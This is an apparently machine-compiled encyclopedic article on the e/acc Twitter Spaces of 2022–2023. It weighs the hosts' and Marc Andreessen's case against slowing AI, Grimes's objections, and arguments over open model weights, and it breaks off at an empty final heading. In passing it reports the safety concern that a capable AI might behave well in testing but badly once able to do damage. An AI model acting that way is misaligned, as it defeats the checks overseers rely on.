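# The e/acc Twitter Spaces hosted by Beff Jezos and Bayeslord (2022–2023)

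## How the Spaces began and who took part

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"), is a movement of people who want faster technological progress, above all in artificial intelligence, and who object to slowing AI down for safety. Its founders trace it to late-night talks in 2021 and 2022 on Twitter Spaces, which are live audio rooms on Twitter (now X). A host opens the room and invites a few speakers, and anyone else on the site can listen or ask to speak.

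The Beff Jezos and Bayeslord accounts hosted these Spaces. In December 2023, Forbes revealed that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and had founded Extropic, which designs computing hardware for AI. Bayeslord stayed pseudonymous. The same month, Verdon said in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon* that Bayeslord was a different person and had written the movement's manifesto with him.

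### Effective altruists, doomers and decels

The movement's name is a pun on effective altruism (EA), whose followers try to do the most good they can using evidence and reasoning. EA started with charitable giving, as the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose explained in *The Automation Race* (2023), and in recent years took up the danger that powerful AI could destroy humanity. Many people worried about that danger work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend.

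Beff and Bayeslord called their opponents "doomers" and "decels", both hostile terms. A doomer thinks advanced AI may well destroy humanity. Their usual example was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about that danger for decades. A decel, short for decelerationist, wants to slow or control technology. Speakers in the Spaces blurred the two terms, which hid real differences. A person can fear extinction from AI and want more alignment research without wanting a ban, and plenty of people who want AI regulation are thinking about scams or lost jobs and never about extinction.

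The hosts contrasted these people with the "techno-capital machine", a phrase with roots in the work of the British philosopher Nick Land. They used it to mean markets and technology seen as one self-adjusting system that steers money and effort to wherever they are useful.

### Talks at three in the morning

The fullest account of how the Spaces began comes from one held around 3 March 2023 with the investor Marc Andreessen (pmarca), which survives as a typed transcript, diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*. Beff said there that he had made anonymous accounts, drifted into Spaces and met Bayeslord and a few others. They talked about the meaning of life and where civilization was heading, and bonded over mocking EAs and AI safety people. Bayeslord remembered the two of them talking at three or four in the morning to five or ten people, maybe twenty. Over a month or two they worked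 out a set of beliefs that they thought many people in tech already held but had no name for, and gave it a joke label. EA was popular, so they decided to troll it. Beff thought someone called Zesty had come up with "e/acc".

On 12 March 2023 they told the story again to the musician Grimes, in a Space preserved in diyhpl.us' *grimes v. e/acc*. This time Bayeslord said that somebody had taken notes one night on what they were telling five people at 2 a.m. The group posted the notes on Substack, a newsletter platform, and the response shocked them.

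Verdon gave a lonelier account in a later Space. AlphaGrowth's *e/acc explained by @BasedBeffJezos* (2024) provides an error-filled machine transcript of it. He said he had been working on a secret project at Google X, Google's experimental lab, and could not discuss it even with most colleagues. He felt isolated in Mountain View and started joining Spaces to find like-minded people. He compared the 3 a.m. sessions to hunters swapping notes around a campfire.

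The hosts' accounts of when the talks began differ slightly. In March 2023, Bayeslord placed them "a year ago", so around March 2022. In the Andreessen Space, Bayeslord also recalled going over a paper on world government with Beff "last January", which probably means January 2022. Verdon told Fridman that the gloom he was reacting against dated from "late 2021, early 2022", and in February 2024 he placed the talks themselves in 2021, qualifying the date with "I think". These accounts are consistent if the loose late-night talk began in late 2021 and the doctrine took shape over a month or two early the next year, but that is a reconstruction, and both hosts were speaking from memory.

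Their accounts also differ on how much they planned. Bayeslord told Andreessen that they had kept their principles short and cryptic more or less by accident, because they were busy and did not want to write 50,000-word rebuttals, and that the success surprised them. In the same conversation Beff called e/acc a designed weapon of "memetic warfare", and by 2024 he was describing a deliberate effort to engineer a viral culture of optimism. He told Grimes that posts need high memetic fitness, the ability to spread readily from person to person, to survive on Twitter. Bayeslord's account is easier to believe for the first months, when the Spaces had five listeners at 2 a.m. The deliberate effort may well have begun after the joke caught on.

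Beff told Grimes that the early speakers were machine-learning engineers at big technology companies who used anonymous accounts to say what they thought without a PR department stepping in. He said friends of his had become depressed because everyone around them treated their work as harmful, and that he wanted an ideology in which engineers were the heroes.

### The newsletter and the *Notes*

In May 2022 four pseudonymous accounts, @BasedBeffJezos, @bayeslord, @zestular (presumably Zesty) and @creatine_cycle, published a newsletter that is the earliest known e/acc text. That month, Beff introduced e/acc on Twitter as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere". Several users replied by asking what it was, according to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis.

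It is less clear who wrote the first post. Bayeslord said only that "someone" took notes. Verdon said in 2024 that the post had gone up on his own original Substack, to which he had apparently lost access. But a web archive holds a copy, dated 2 June 2022, of a post on effective accelerationism from a Substack under the name Swarthy, and the follow-up that Verdon and Bayeslord wrote that July credits "the original post by Swarthy". Swarthy could be one of the four accounts or a fifth person.

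On 10 July 2022 Beff Jezos and Bayeslord (2022) published the better-known follow-up, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of points that they said followed "several of our public and private conversations". Near the end they told readers that they often hosted Twitter Spaces on these ideas. This is good evidence for the Spaces because they wrote it while the talks were going on, before they had an origin story to embellish. Private conversations also shaped the doctrine, so nobody can now tell which parts came from the Spaces. The physics may be mostly Verdon's own, since he said in 2024 that he was founding his company around then, had thermodynamics on his mind, and wrote the post partly as notes for himself.

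The argument runs like this:

1. Life is matter that has settled into arrangements good at drawing energy from their surroundings and using it to preserve and copy themselves. The physicist Jeremy England calls this process dissipative adaptation.
2. The laws of physics make some futures exponentially more probable than others. The favoured ones are those in which matter has captured more free energy (energy that can do work) and turned it into more entropy (roughly, energy too spread out to use).
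3. Things that copy themselves burn through free energy faster, so evolution is a special case of this tendency. Intelligence is a quicker form of the same adaptation, because it lets a creature spot patterns that lead to resources. Consciousness appears once intelligence passes some threshold of scale.
4. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" made of many agents. Under capitalism they compete, and resources go to the ones that are useful to civilization as a whole. Capitalism is therefore a form of intelligence too.
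5. A population adapts faster the more its members vary. The authors take this from the biologist Ronald Fisher, whose theorem ties the rise in average fitness to the variance in fitness.
6. Central control reduces variance. It also works badly, because planners use simple models of a chaotic system, information decays on its way up to them, and corruption at the top reaches everything below.
7. People should therefore trust the adaptive process and speed it up, in line with the "will of the universe". Nothing ties that process to human bodies. Most free energy lies beyond the solar system, and intelligence will have to move into non-biological material to reach it.

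Most of the weight rests on the second step, which the authors derive from a "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem". No single theorem has that name. The phrase runs together three related results: the Jarzynski equality, the Crooks fluctuation theorem and the fluctuation-dissipation theorem. Crooks's comes closest to what they need. For a system exchanging heat with surroundings at a steady temperature, it can be written as

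P(path) / P(reversed path) = e^(ΔS/k)

where ΔS is the total entropy that the path produces and k is Boltzmann's constant. A process that makes a great deal of entropy is thus extremely unlikely to run backwards. But the formula compares a process with its own reverse. It does not by itself rank one future of civilization above another, and getting from there to living things takes England's further theory, which the journalist Io Dodds, in *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future* (2024), called "novel but contested". The fifth step has a similar gap. Fisher's theorem concerns heritable differences among organisms, and it reaches companies and regulations only if one grants that a company is an organism in the relevant sense.

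Even if all the physics held, the last step would not follow, because matter's tendency to do something is no reason to help it along. A reader made this point in a comment under the *Notes*, imagining a doctor who declines to treat a patient's cancer because the universe wants the nutrients in her body back. One can also ask why a tendency built into physics should need a movement. Verdon answered in the Fridman interview that physics favours growth only statistically, and that people who believe in a better future and act on it make that future more likely. That is a reasonable case for optimism, but it depends little on thermodynamics.

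### The speakers in March 2023

Both typed transcripts come from Spaces with a famous guest, so neither is much like the sessions at three in the morning. Grimes spoke in hers while a children's playdate went on around her. Some of the earlier tone survived in that Space, which Bayeslord opened with a spoof sales pitch for timeshares in the singularity, the imagined point at which technology outruns human control.

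Besides the hosts, the Andreessen Space had three named speakers. Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued for faster growth and then asked whether that was e/acc. A speaker listed as Amjad asked many of the questions, almost as an interviewer. The transcripts never give his surname, but he is very probably Amjad Masad, the head of the coding company Replit, because he told a story about Replit's AI doing something "we didn't program it to do". The transcripts also give no surname or job for the third speaker, "anton", who talked about technology as the cure for hunger and early death. A few lines have only question marks in place of a speaker's name. Amjad remarked that the weights of Meta's language model LLaMA, the trained numbers that make it work, had gone onto BitTorrent that day, which fits the date of about 3 March.

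Amjad and anton returned for the Grimes Space. Grimes, who had never done a Space before, came to object to the way the hosts talked in public. She mentioned that Chelsea Voss was with her, but the transcript has no lines for Voss and no explanation of Voss's role.

### How far to trust the transcripts

Bryan Bishop, a software developer who posts as kanzure, published both transcripts and very probably typed them as people talked. Bitcoin Magazine's *Want to Learn About Bitcoin?* describes how he has transcribed hundreds of Bitcoin talks this way, typing up to 200 words a minute, and likes to publish before the speaker has sat down. He told the magazine that "sometimes my own ideas spill out" when he fills gaps, and that most errors are his own. The transcripts are therefore more reliable for the general sense of a conversation than for its exact wording.

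Some errors in the transcripts are easy to catch. Beff complains to Grimes about the "shibboleth" meme, but the word should be "shoggoth", a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories. The meme shows a language model as such a monster wearing a friendly mask. Other errors could mislead readers. Amjad appears to quote the investor Peter Thiel as saying that AI and crypto are both communist, when Thiel's well-known line was that crypto is libertarian and AI is communist. In the Grimes transcript, a line under Beff's name seems to address Beff, so the label may well be wrong and the speaker may be Bayeslord. This matters to anyone who wants to attribute a particular sentence to one host. Roose quoted Verdon from a transcript of the Grimes Space and tidied the wording a little, so his newspaper quotation is not an independent check on the transcript.

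Other claims are imprecise even if Bishop typed them perfectly. Bayeslord told Grimes that they were "in 1000s of hours now" of Twitter Spaces. Two thousand hours over the preceding year would come to about five and a half hours every day, on top of jobs and, in Verdon's case, a new company. Perhaps they left Spaces running in the background, or Bayeslord was adding up everyone's hours. The figure is a speaker's guess, so it is only safe to say that they spent a great many hours in Spaces.

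## The case the hosts and Marc Andreessen made against slowing AI

The hosts and Andreessen made a fairly serious case against slowing AI in their Space, though it came out in pieces, between jokes and digressions. They argued that growth has been too slow for fifty years and that AI could speed it up. They also argued that nobody knows enough to steer a civilization from the centre, and that markets already steer it well. Finally, they argued that anyone who tries to slow AI for safety's sake will end up needing a frightening amount of power.

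### Fifty years of stagnation

Andreessen called himself an "un-ironic accelerationist". He said he just wanted more material progress, while most accelerationists on the left and right want to speed things up until something breaks. He brought up *Future Shock*, the 1970 book about people overwhelmed by change, and said that the trouble since then had been too little change. The harm is easy to overlook, he argued, because it consists of gains in welfare that never arrived. It also makes politics worse, since people who don't expect the economy to grow start fighting over how to divide it. When asked whether this was e/acc, Beff agreed that it was.

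Because growth compounds, an economy that grows at 3% a year for fifty years ends up about 63% bigger than one that grows at 2%. Productivity did grow more slowly after the early 1970s than in the decades before, but "stagnation" is a strong word for this, since American income per head more than doubled over the period.

Andreessen blamed a change in values. He said that people admired builders for most of history, but that under the precautionary principle they now presume anything new is harmful and give moral credit to those who block it. Amjad added that nobody seems to count the harm done by holding back. They had a point, since officials are far more likely to face an inquiry for approving a dangerous drug than for delaying a good one. But Andreessen was describing an extreme version of the principle. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full certainty is no excuse for postponing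 cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

The speaker called anton put some of the blame on technologists. Anton said that thirty years of software had made people better at coordinating without adding much to their power over nature, and that the public would believe in progress again once engineers delivered it. The timing supports anton's view, since hardly anyone worked on AI safety before the 2000s and so it can't have caused a slowdown that began in the 1970s. Someone can also want reactors and vaccines built much faster while wanting to go slowly with one technology that might kill everyone.

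The argument therefore has to be about AI itself, and its best later defence comes, unexpectedly, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares building AI far smarter than people to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. Everyone now alive is going to die, and such an AI might cure ageing. Bostrom finds that if only existing people count, even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

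Whether delay improves a person's chances depends on how much it reduces the risk and whether that person is already alive. As a simplified example, suppose that launching now carries a 20% risk of killing everyone, and that ten years of safety work would halve it. A person with a 1% chance of dying each year has about a 90% chance of living through the delay. That person's chance of reaching the good outcome is 80% with an immediate launch and about 81% (0.9 × 0.9) with the delay. For someone not yet born, the delay raises the chance from 80% to 90%. If the ten years of work didn't reduce the risk at all, delay would cut the living person's chance to about 72% and leave the unborn person's at 80%.

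The dispute therefore depends on how much a year of delay would improve safety, and on whether future people count. *The standard case for delaying AI*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says advocates of delay usually reason that the harm to people alive today is real but negligible next to the value of a lower risk of extinction. In a preface to an online posting of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom warned that he had set the risk-minimizing perspective aside. For many settings of his model, he also favours a short pause just before full deployment, which is more cautious than anything said in the Space. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, still called accelerationism of this kind "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

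### Central planners and local experiments

Bayeslord thought safety advocates showed hubris in believing they could write down rules for a very complex system and get it to go where they wanted. Bayeslord said that might work for tomorrow, and perhaps for next week, but that the idea was "laughable" over thousands or millions of years.

Beff explained the alternative in engineering terms. To adapt, a system has to run a loop in which it perceives what is happening, predicts what comes next and acts on it. He argued that a single central loop does this badly for a whole society. Companies run many small loops, and each company can earn money by fixing problems it notices nearby. This is close to Friedrich Hayek's argument that prices make use of local knowledge no planner could collect. Beff gave the example of Covid, when China committed early to one policy for the whole country, while American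 states tried different policies and, he said, found a good trade-off much sooner.

The example is weaker than he made it sound. The United States had recorded more than a million Covid deaths by then, and infections crossed state lines, so one state's failed experiment also harmed its neighbours. Local trial and error works when the harm from errors stays local, as when a restaurant poisons its customers and closes. People who worry about AI expect some of its failures to spread as the virus did, or faster.

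Bayeslord's argument is a good one against a blueprint for the long-term future, and some effective altruists did talk in those terms. It is much weaker against a safety test that regulators can revise next year. Regulators don't need a thousand-year plan to require that a company test a model for help with biological weapons before releasing it.

### What Fisher's theorem supports

Beff also returned to Ronald Fisher's theorems, which the *Notes* had cited. He said they apply to anything with a "parameter space", meaning any set of features that can vary. From them he argued that going fast requires embracing variance and control requires eliminating it, so slowing things down and seeking control were the same goal. He acknowledged that more variance brings both more upside and more downside.

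In its simple form, the theorem is

gain in mean fitness per generation = variance in fitness / mean fitness

Fitness is roughly a type's average success at surviving and leaving copies, and variance measures how widely the types differ in fitness. *Derivation of Fisher’s Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* gives the proof in a few lines. Selection multiplies each type's share of the population by its fitness and divides by the mean fitness. Mean fitness therefore rises by the variance divided by the old mean.

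Suppose half of a population has fitness 0.9 and the other half has fitness 1.1. The mean is 1 and the variance is 0.01. After one generation, the fitter half makes up 55% of the population and mean fitness is 1.01, a gain of 0.01. If the halves instead have fitness 0.5 and 1.5, the spread is five times as large and the variance is 0.25. The fitter half then grows to 75% and mean fitness rises to 1.25, a gain 25 times as large as in the first case.

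So far this supports Beff's argument. The mathematician John Baez's version of the theorem, in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (2021), also gives some support for extending the argument from animals to companies, because it covers any kind of self-replicating entity. Business practices that spread in proportion to their success might qualify.

The gains shrink, though. In the second example, another generation brings the fitter type to 90% but raises mean fitness by only 0.15, and mean fitness can never exceed 1.5. Selection uses up the variance that drives it, so progress needs a steady supply of new variants. A company that wins the whole market can destroy variety as thoroughly as a regulator can.

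Baez also points out that the simple rule holds only in special cases, such as when each type's fitness stays fixed, whereas fitness often depends on which other types are present. Suppose that AI companies that skip safety tests ship sooner and take customers from those that don't. The careless companies multiply, the careful ones copy them to survive, and every company may end up worse off than when all were careful. Variance in fitness guarantees change in this case, but the change need not be progress. Fisher himself placed the theorem inside a larger model with a separate term for a worsening environment, as Grafen (2020) explains in *A simple completion of Fisher’s fundamental theorem of natural selection*.

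The argument's most serious omission is losses that end the process. A population can lose half its members and carry on. But suppose the same numbers describe a single civilization that either grows or shrinks by half each decade. Five good decades and five bad ones leave it with 24% of what it started with, because one of each multiplies its size by 1.5 × 0.5, or 0.75. With the narrow spread of 0.9 and 1.1, it keeps 95%. Variance speeds up selection among many separate lines, but it reduces the long-run growth of a single line that has to live through every outcome. Doomers fear that advanced AI puts all of humanity into a single trial, where no later success could make up for an outcome of zero.

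Fitness is also different from welfare, since a flu strain can be very fit and still harm people. Beff partly conceded this later in the Space, when he warned that people who scroll TikTok are following a "local gradient of rewards" and told listeners to use discipline to override it. If incentives can lead a person to a bad outcome, they can presumably do the same to a market.

### Capitalism as an intelligence

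The *Notes* had already called capitalism a form of intelligence, and in the Space Beff based career advice on that idea. He said frustrated engineers should quit their jobs, build something useful in the long term and let the techno-capital machine reward them, as it had rewarded Elon Musk.

Andreessen also made a historical argument, offering to "channel my inner Nick Land" and warning that he was no expert. He said that growth suddenly took off three or four centuries ago, when writing, mathematics, science and financial markets came together. In his account, intelligence has been building up since then in the whole system of technology and finance, beyond any one person's mind, and a modern company, made of people and machines working together, is already a crude AI. On this view, people have been building AI the hard way for 300 years and are now starting to do it properly, so there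 is little reason to treat it as something alien.

Land would accept much of this history but draw a much darker conclusion. According to Kritik Bakis' *Silicon Valley’s Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher*, in 1993 he called capitalism "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence. His *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* describes capitalism as a runaway loop in which commerce and industry stimulate each other without limit. He writes that "Mankind is its temporary host, not its master," and that it has no purpose beyond its own growth.

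The speakers knew about this side of Land's thinking. Amjad told the room that the machine might serve an alien intelligence rather than humanity, and Andreessen added that in Land's picture people might be its slaves. They then dropped the subject, and Amjad said that e/acc was different because it believed capitalism "keeps giving". Andreessen said, "It's actually good," and Amjad replied that this made effective accelerationism effective.

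Nobody in the Space argued for replacing Land's runaway loop with Beff's local ones, though this changes the theory a great deal. Beff's loops correct errors, as a thermostat does, while Land's loop feeds on itself, and he explicitly contrasts it with thermostats. Without the runaway loop, the theory is mostly a case for free markets. The blogger Xenogothic dismissed e/acc as exactly that in *Effective Accelerationism* (2023), calling it a rebranding of "neoliberalist market optimism".

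The speakers could reasonably have argued that for three centuries companies have needed people as workers and customers, so capitalism could seldom grow for long without making many of them richer. Safety advocates would reply that AI able to do all the work might remove that need. The historical record would then be a poor guide to what comes next, and Land's description would be a reason to slow down.

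### Bostrom's panopticon

Bayeslord traced the fear of concentrated power to a 2019 paper by Bostrom. "Super paraphrasing", Bayeslord said that it recommended a global panopticon with predictive policing and a world government. This had come to seem more realistic because of the pandemic and the political spending of Sam Bankman-Fried, the crypto billionaire and effective altruist whose exchange collapsed in November 2022.

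Bostrom's argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* is conditional. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey, but the urn may also hold a black ball, a technology that destroys the civilization that discovers it. His main example is a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million, or more than 8,000 in a world of eight billion, would want to cause mass destruction and could not be deterred.

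The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, devastation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals, no global body can reliably stop states, and people's motives vary widely. Devastation means harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

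The panopticon illustrates what a general defence against such individuals could require. Everyone would wear a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones, and software would pass anything suspicious to human officers. Bostrom calculates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output.

Bostrom calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it's false. He says it gives a reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, but that other considerations might outweigh that reason. He doesn't say whether they do, so "recommendation" is the wrong word. He also warns that despots could use the surveillance system against rebels, and that a world government in the wrong hands might never permit an alternative.

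But Bayeslord's warning had a basis in Bostrom's own argument. Bostrom argues that waiting for a clear danger could leave too little time to build the system, and that some added risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting. He also notes that one superpower strong enough to impose its will could serve this narrow purpose. A reader who fears tyranny more than black balls has reason to be alarmed. However, Bostrom suggests starting with milder measures, such as background checks in some biology labs. He also presents the principle of slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones, which is a more direct rival to e/acc than the neck cameras are.

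### Chips, priests and Lenin

Bayeslord also mentioned nearer-term proposals to license the training of large models and to regulate GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, and called chips the most fragile point in the supply chain. Beff imagined Nvidia selling GPUs only to organizations that a "priesthood" had approved. The rhetoric has a good argument behind it. Regulators will look for the narrowest point in the supply chain to enforce a rule on AI, and whoever controls that point controls who gets AI. Andreessen thought that Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, had already strengthened the large companies it was supposed to restrain.

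Leaving AI alone may concentrate power too. Beff admitted that organizations with massive supercomputers had the advantage for now. Bayeslord expected more centralization over the next couple of years if better models needed far more computing power. Both hoped that freely shared models would counter this, which became a sore point with Grimes. A plan to slow AI need not give one authority control of it. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 while spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The hosts were right to ask whether any government could enforce such a plan without becoming very powerful.

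Andreessen saw "the communist impulse" behind such plans, in intellectuals in San Francisco or Oxford who want to work out the best path for civilization and impose it through the state. When Amjad asked about people scribbling on AI safety, Andreessen warned against scribblers and the governments that back them, using Lenin as his example. In his telling, Lenin was a crank who spent 25 years in exile in Switzerland, writing articles nobody read. Then the First World War broke Russia, the German government sent him home on a sealed train with money, and he took power.

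Some of the history is inaccurate. Lenin spent about half that time abroad, only part of it in Switzerland, and he had led an organized party since 1903. Fringe ideas can still win quickly in a crisis if they're already available and a state finds them useful. But a story chosen because the scribbler won can't show how often such people succeed, and Bayeslord said in the same Space that it was hard to get regulators to see that AI mattered at all. The warning also applies to any tidy philosophy with powerful supporters. Sobchak reports in *In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’* that Andreessen has since become an official adviser to the White House, and Andreessen lists Land as a "patron saint".

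### The exchange about violence

Near the end, Andreessen asked what might turn any of this physically violent. Bayeslord said that they had talked about it a lot in private and that it was controversial to bring up. Beff answered more lightly, saying that e/accs and EAs went to the same parties and that it was all good.

Andreessen worried that apocalyptic rhetoric could lead to violence. If you literally believed the world was ending, he said, "You would do anything." His worry was partly personal. He was young and publicly visible in tech when Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, was mailing bombs to people connected with technology, and he said he had never opened physical mail since. Beff hoped the other side would never hunt down AI researchers, but thought it might.

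The belief that AI threatens extinction does not justify every act meant to prevent it. Killing a researcher wouldn't prevent extinction, since others would carry on the work and the public would turn against the cause. Most people also think murder is wrong whatever they expect of the future. This is a sound answer for people who reason carefully, but Andreessen was also asking about disordered people, and it offers little reassurance about them.

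Bayeslord came back to the subject in the last recorded remarks. Some people had accused e/acc of leaning towards violence, and Bayeslord responded, "I disavow any and all physical violence in the name of e/acc." Bayeslord said acceleration was already under way and built into how the universe works, so nobody needed to fight for it. That reasoning is shaky, because Bayeslord had just called the chip supply dangerously fragile, but the disavowal was unconditional. If violence did happen, Bayeslord added, people should try to understand it and otherwise give it as little attention as possible.

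## What Grimes and other critics answered

Grimes was a friendly critic. In the Space of 12 March 2023, transcribed at diyhpl.us, she called herself "pretty anti-doomer" and said she wanted AI used in medicine and science. She declined to take a position on the technical side of alignment because she didn't know enough about it. When Bayeslord struggled late in the conversation to find the real points of tension, she replied that there weren't any, only problems of communication. But they did disagree about who should get powerful models and how far to trust evolution and markets.

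### Whether the jokes backfired

Grimes said the hosts' posts were scaring people who knew nothing about e/acc. Several of them had sent her a recent tweet in which one host said, roughly, that the choice was acceleration or Skynet, the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films. Talk of how futile it was to try to stop acceleration had a similar effect. She thought such talk drove non-profits to lobby for regulation and might bring about the rules the hosts feared. She said she had recently begged a powerful lobbyist not to push for regulation.

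Bayeslord asked how politicians had described accelerationism. Grimes could recall only that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had brought up AI the year before, and conceded that this wasn't about e/acc. One lobbyist is weak evidence, and the public was about to hear about doom directly from the doomers. Amjad predicted in the same Space that Yudkowsky's message would go mainstream that year or the next. Seventeen days later, *Time* published Yudkowsky's essay calling for a worldwide halt to large AI training runs.

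She also worried that the memes made people embarrassed to talk about safety. At parties, she said, people who only wanted researchers to understand what happens inside these models would first apologize at length and insist that they weren't doomers. This is better evidence, since she was describing what she had seen. If this was common, it was a serious problem, because engineers who are embarrassed to mention faults will fix fewer of them.

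Grimes also asked for less "dunking" on Yudkowsky, partly out of kindness and partly to warn that movements fail when they look hostile or aggressively male. She added that mockery publicizes the other side, because someone who sees the word "doomer" in a joke may look it up and find far more written about doom than about optimism.

Beff refused to soften his approach. He described e/acc as a few anonymous former big-tech employees up against a man who had been "a big deal for a long time" and whose ideas had reached the executives in charge of AI. He said doomer ideas left some people depressed, and that ridiculing a frightening idea can calm people down. He expected that, if nobody fought back, large companies would use safety as a pretext for rules that kept out competitors.

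The claim to be underdogs was fair in terms of numbers, though one of the best-known investors in technology had joined their Space about nine days earlier. Ridicule may well help someone who already half suspects a fear is silly, but it probably does less for someone who has never heard the argument, because they learn about the fear from the joke but not the answer to it.

Bayeslord gave a more careful defence, saying that some people choose messages because they will spread, while the hosts started from what they believed and then phrased it to spread. Even if that's true, it doesn't answer Grimes, who was talking about what strangers hear. People who shorten a belief into a slogan usually drop the qualifications first. Grimes advised the hosts to assume that the whole world was reading, and to open new anonymous accounts if they wanted to post nonsense.

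Beff and Grimes also disagreed about guilt. Beff blamed doomers for his engineer friends' misery, but Grimes said that unease comes with power: "When you feel pain, it's because you're causing pain." She thought optimists should examine the feeling before blaming it on doomers, though she didn't think it was a reason to stop building.

Later polling bears on one of Bayeslord's predictions, though it can't show who was right about the memes. In the Andreessen Space, also transcribed at diyhpl.us, Bayeslord expected ordinary people to get used to ChatGPT and grow attached to its comforts, which would be "probably almost enough" to win them over. Chatbots did become everyday tools. But a poll published in March 2026 by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse imagery, found that 82% of UK adults believed the government must ensure that "uncensored"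 AI systems are made safe by design (*‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*, 2026). The word "uncensored" may have pushed the figure up, and the question didn't measure how many people fear extinction or whether e/acc memes gave anyone that fear. The result does suggest that familiarity with AI hasn't turned the British public against regulating it.

### Everyone was for alignment

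Beff told Grimes that he and Bayeslord were "probably more pro-alignment than a lot of the doomers". As an engineer, he wanted AI that worked for people, and he suggested that alignment might need a plainer name. He objected to the shoggoth meme because he thought GPT reflects humanity, so calling it a monster means calling people monsters. He also complained that doomers dismissed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly.

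Beff was conflating two groups. Some doomers thought RLHF was hopeless for controlling an AI smarter than people. But researchers worried about AI safety had done much to develop the method, in a 2017 paper from OpenAI and DeepMind. Grimes pointed out a similar mistake about the meme, whose creator she described as "incredibly optimistic".

Bayeslord was more precise, saying that there was nothing wrong with alignment work and that people should want models to be predictable and to listen to them. Bayeslord also praised Anthropic's interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, and said that people from the circle around MIRI, Yudkowsky's research institute, were now doing important work. Bayeslord objected to requiring a licence to use an advanced GPU, and to hoping that a skirmish over Taiwan would destroy its chip factories. Few safety researchers wanted the factories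 destroyed, so the actual disagreement was over licences and limits on chips.

Grimes sided with the hosts in that quarrel. She said people had attacked her for demanding government regulation when she only wanted the leading companies to regulate themselves. Her one firm request was for interpretability, which Bayeslord had already endorsed.

The rest of the disagreement with safety researchers was about how likely catastrophe is and whether there would be any warning. If AI fails the way ordinary products do, customers will notice the faults and companies will fix them, which makes alignment a form of quality control. Many safety researchers fear instead that a capable model will behave well in testing but badly once it has the power to do damage, so customers would notice the fault too late. Someone who puts the chance of this at 10% will see licensing as a worthwhile precaution, while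 someone who thinks it very unlikely will see little benefit in it.

Beff said the laws of physics and the basics of machine learning made it unlikely, but he didn't explain why. He brought up the scientists on the atomic bomb project who wondered whether an explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and said, "They did the math." The example is awkward for him because the physicists got their reassuring answer before the first test, using well-understood equations. Nobody has a comparable calculation for advanced AI, and much of what safety researchers want is for developers to check before they proceed.

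The e/acc side wasn't united on control either. Amjad had told Andreessen he found it amazing that neural networks work because they are "untamable", since nobody writes their weights by hand. Bayeslord wanted models to be predictable tools. A person can hold both views, but has to give one up whenever a model does something dangerous.

Grimes's most ambitious proposal was to slow AI slightly and speed up human intelligence through better schools, genetic selection and brain-computer interfaces. Beff liked the technologies but wanted the techno-capital machine to allocate money among them. She replied that capitalism isn't intelligent, though it should be. When Beff said that the same principle drove evolution and markets, she pointed to the mass extinctions and said, "Life was not well assembled." Bayeslord treated the extinctions as fluctuations around average growth. That may reassure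 someone concerned with life as a whole over a billion years, but average growth doesn't protect any particular species, and Grimes had said she wanted to fight for humans.

### The argument over LLaMA

The weights of Meta's LLaMA had been on BitTorrent for little more than a week. Amjad was delighted and said a hacker in Europe had rewritten the software to run the model on a $2,000 MacBook. He contrasted this with OpenAI, which had held back GPT-2 in 2019 over fears of misuse and then kept the weights of GPT-3 private. He thought some people had used safety as an excuse and others had been sincere but mistaken. Either way, in his view, the world had lost three years in which tinkerers could have built on each other's work, as they had with the image generator Stable Diffusion.

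He had a point about GPT-2. OpenAI released the full model that November, after saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. But three years is probably too long an estimate for GPT-3, which came out in 2020. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, which take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, far more than any laptop could handle. Hobbyists compressed the smallest LLaMA, which has about 7 billion parameters, to half a byte per parameter, or 3.5 gigabytes. They could do this because Meta had trained small models for longer and new compression software had been written. Publishing GPT-3 in 2020 would have helped universities and companies with racks of servers much more than people with MacBooks.

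Bayeslord had offered Andreessen a more interesting argument, called "alpha dissipation". Alpha is investors' slang for an edge over everyone else. If companies keep strong models behind a paid service while most people and institutions have weak tools, a criminal who obtains a strong model has a large advantage. If the models spread widely, banks, hospitals and everyone else can upgrade their defences as attackers upgrade their tools, and the advantage shrinks. Bayeslord thought no central body could manage all those upgrades.

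This works best when the same tool can be used for both attack and defence. For example, a model that finds holes in software can help the owner close them, if the owner acts before an attacker does. This works badly when the victim can't use the technology to undo the harm.

Grimes objected instead that harm may come one, two or even four years after something gets out, so a quiet week after the leak proved nothing. She also thought that between 2% and 4% of people were sociopaths or psychopaths, most of them with very high IQs. She gave no source for the figure, and studies have found little connection between psychopathy and intelligence. Her argument needs neither claim. Even if only one person in a million is bent on mass destruction, Bostrom's figure, ten million downloads would give the model to ten such people, and no one could recall it.

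### What has happened since the leak

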